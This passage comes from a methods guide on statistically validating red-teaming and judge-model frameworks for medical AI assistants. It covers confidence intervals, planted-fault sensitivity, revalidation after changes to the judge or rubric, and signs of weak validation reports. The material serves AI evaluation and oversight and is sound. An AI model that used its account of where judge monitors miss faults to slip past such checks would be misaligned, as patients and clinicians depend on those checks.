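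Several ratings of one conversation are linked for similar reasons. VERA-MH's clinicians produced 1,350 ratings, but three of them read each conversation, and an ambiguous message could mislead all three. Ratings on the five dimensions are also linked, because if a rater decides a user shows no sign of risk, the form automatically marks the other four dimensions "Not Relevant", so one decision produces five ratings. Bentley and colleagues therefore calculated their interval by resampling whole conversations. They also recalculated alpha without most of these automatic ratings and found little change.

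Conversations can also be linked, for example by sharing a persona. VERA-MH's 90 conversations came from ten personas, nine each, so a persona that confused the raters once may have done so nine times. A team that wants 300 reasonably independent conversations should write many more personas rather than run the same ten thirty times each. MedSafe-Dx shows how much links between cases can add to the uncertainty in a score. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5 on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is what a model would get by giving every patient the same warning. The interval was 69.5 to 77.3 when Cortico Health Technologies resampled patients within each medical condition, but 56.6 to 87.3 when it resampled the conditions too. The narrower interval applies only to the conditions in the test, so a claim about similar conditions that the test left out needs the wider one.

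For validating the judge model, the number of dangerous conversations matters more than the total. If a quarter of the 300 are dangerous, the team has 75 on which to measure sensitivity. If the judge catches 90% of those, the estimate is uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way, and reducing that to 5 points would take about 140 dangerous conversations. If only 2% of the 300 were dangerous, the team would have six, too few to measure sensitivity well, so it has to choose scenarios that provoke failures.

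With planted faults, a framework that detects 48 of 60 has a sensitivity of 80%, and the uncertainty is:

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 60) ≈ 0.10, or 10 percentage points either way

Halving the uncertainty would take about 250 faults. Results for a single type of fault are much less certain. If 15 of the 60 faults concern medicines and the framework finds 12 of them, its sensitivity to medication faults could be from 52% to 96%.

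The stage 5 threshold of 49 faults puts the lower end of the interval at about 70%. A framework that truly detects 90% of such faults would almost always pass, but one that detects 80% would pass only about 45% of the time. Given three attempts with new faults, the second framework would have an 83% chance of passing at least once, so the plan should limit the number of attempts.

Stage 6 needs the largest sample. If the framework predicts 20 missed emergencies in 10,000 conversations, chance alone could produce anything from 12 to 29. A sample of that size can show that a prediction is off by a factor of three, but not that it is off by a fifth. Clinicians would read only the conversations that a screen flags and a random sample of the rest.

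### What a smaller hospital can do first

A hospital that can spare 40 hours of clinicians' time should choose one decision and one harm, such as missed emergencies after surgery. It should start with a published framework if one fits, because a new rubric takes time to write and would itself need validating. Two clinicians, one of them from a neighbouring hospital, could independently score the assistant's replies to 100 real questions from patients who have agreed to this use. At five minutes per reply, that would take about 17 hours between them. They could then compare their verdicts with the judge's and test the framework on ten copies of the assistant with obvious planted faults and ten clean ones.

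A study this small can give stronger evidence against a framework than for it. If the framework finds only four of the ten faults, the hospital can be fairly sure it isn't good enough, because a framework with 80% sensitivity would find four or fewer less than 1% of the time. If the framework finds all ten, its sensitivity to such faults could still be as low as 69%.

The hospital may then claim that the framework found all ten obvious faults, and report how often the judge agreed with two clinicians on 100 replies from one version of the assistant. It may use the framework to find examples of bad answers and decide which conversations a nurse should read first. It shouldn't call the framework validated or use a clean result as a reason to stop the nurse's checks.

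Several small hospitals could gather more evidence by working together. If six used the same frozen framework and each planted ten different faults, they could pool results from 60 faults, provided their assistants were similar enough.

### When to validate again

A routine update to an assistant shouldn't require repeating the whole validation protocol, because the framework exists to test new versions. Clinicians should still score a small sample of each new version's replies, because VERA-MH's judge agreed with clinicians much more closely on some chatbots than on others. Four kinds of change require more validation than this.

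| Change | What could go wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New judge model | It misses faults that the old judge caught | Stage 4 on the saved conversations, then stage 5 |
| Changed rubric | Clinicians interpret the new wording differently | Stages 3 to 5, with new conversations |
| New type of assistant | Old scenarios omit its main risks, such as booking the wrong appointment | All six stages |
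| New patient group | The simulated users, clinicians and judge misread how these patients describe symptoms | Stages 2 to 6 for that group, after revising the claim |

Bentley and colleagues found that when the same judge model scored the same conversations five times, alpha was between 0.92 and 0.98, depending on the model. Between two different judge models, it was as low as 0.73. Replacing the judge is therefore likely to change far more verdicts than rerunning the old one.

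Even removing part of a rubric can change the overall result. When rating whether a chatbot had guided the user to human care, GPT-4o was harsher than the clinicians' consensus in 13.3% of comparisons and milder in 5.3%. On whether the chatbot respected the limits of an AI, it was harsher in 11.8% and milder in 15.8%. Its harsher and milder ratings balanced over the whole rubric, but they wouldn't if the developers dropped either dimension.

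A new type of assistant may need a different rubric as well as new scenarios. Bentley and colleagues suggest separate versions for wellness tools and regulated devices, and for chatbots with and without a clinician involved. New patient groups also need their own tests. VERA-MH's study used adult personas, so it can't support using the framework to approve a chatbot for teenagers.

The judge's provider may also change the model without telling anyone. The hospital can check for this by running the judge on the same 200 saved replies every month. If about 2% of the verdicts normally differ between runs, the hospital should expect about four differences. Fifteen would almost certainly mean that the judge or its settings had changed.

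### Judging someone else's validation study

Medical researchers have standards for reporting studies like these, although they wrote them for medical measurements and tests. For agreement between raters, the current standard is the 15-item GRRAS checklist from 2011. *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies in health* (Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues, 2026) describes work on a replacement, GRRAS-COSMIN, which was still in development in July 2026. How a team chose its test cases deserves particular attention, because selecting only high-quality cases, or cases from an unusual clinic, can bias a test set (*Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology*).

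STARD-AI, which covers AI systems that diagnose disease, is the closest standard for the judge model and the planted faults. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extends the 2015 STARD checklist. In a red-teaming study, the framework corresponds to the diagnostic test, the copies of the assistant to the patients, and the planted fault to the disease.

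A complete report can still describe a bad study. *QUADAS-3* (2026) is the current tool for judging whether the design of a diagnostic-accuracy study could have distorted its results. Its users first describe an ideal trial and then compare the real study with it. They also assess each accuracy estimate separately, which suits red teaming because a study might measure its judge's sensitivity well and its framework's sensitivity badly.

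A reviewer who has little time can start with the warning signs below. The wording in the second column is invented.

| Warning sign | What it might look like in a report |
|---|---|
| The claim goes beyond the evidence | "The framework ensures patient safety", after a study of agreement between raters |
| Linked ratings counted as separate cases | "We analysed 4,500 ratings", with no number of conversations |
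| High agreement on a set with few faults | "The judge was 96% accurate", when 95% of the replies were acceptable |
| Thresholds chosen late | "Agreement exceeded our target of 0.70", with no dated plan |
| Cases removed after the results | "We excluded 31 ambiguous conversations", with no analysis that includes them |
| Missing rounds | "The final rubric passed every criterion", with no mention of earlier rubrics |
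| A reference standard that isn't independent | "Experts confirmed the judge's scores", when the experts had seen those scores or worked for the developer |
| No clean systems | "The framework detected all 20 faults", with no false alarm rate |
| Evidence from another version | "Our validated framework", citing a study with a different judge or rubric |
| A checklist named but not supplied | "We followed STARD-AI", with no completed checklist |
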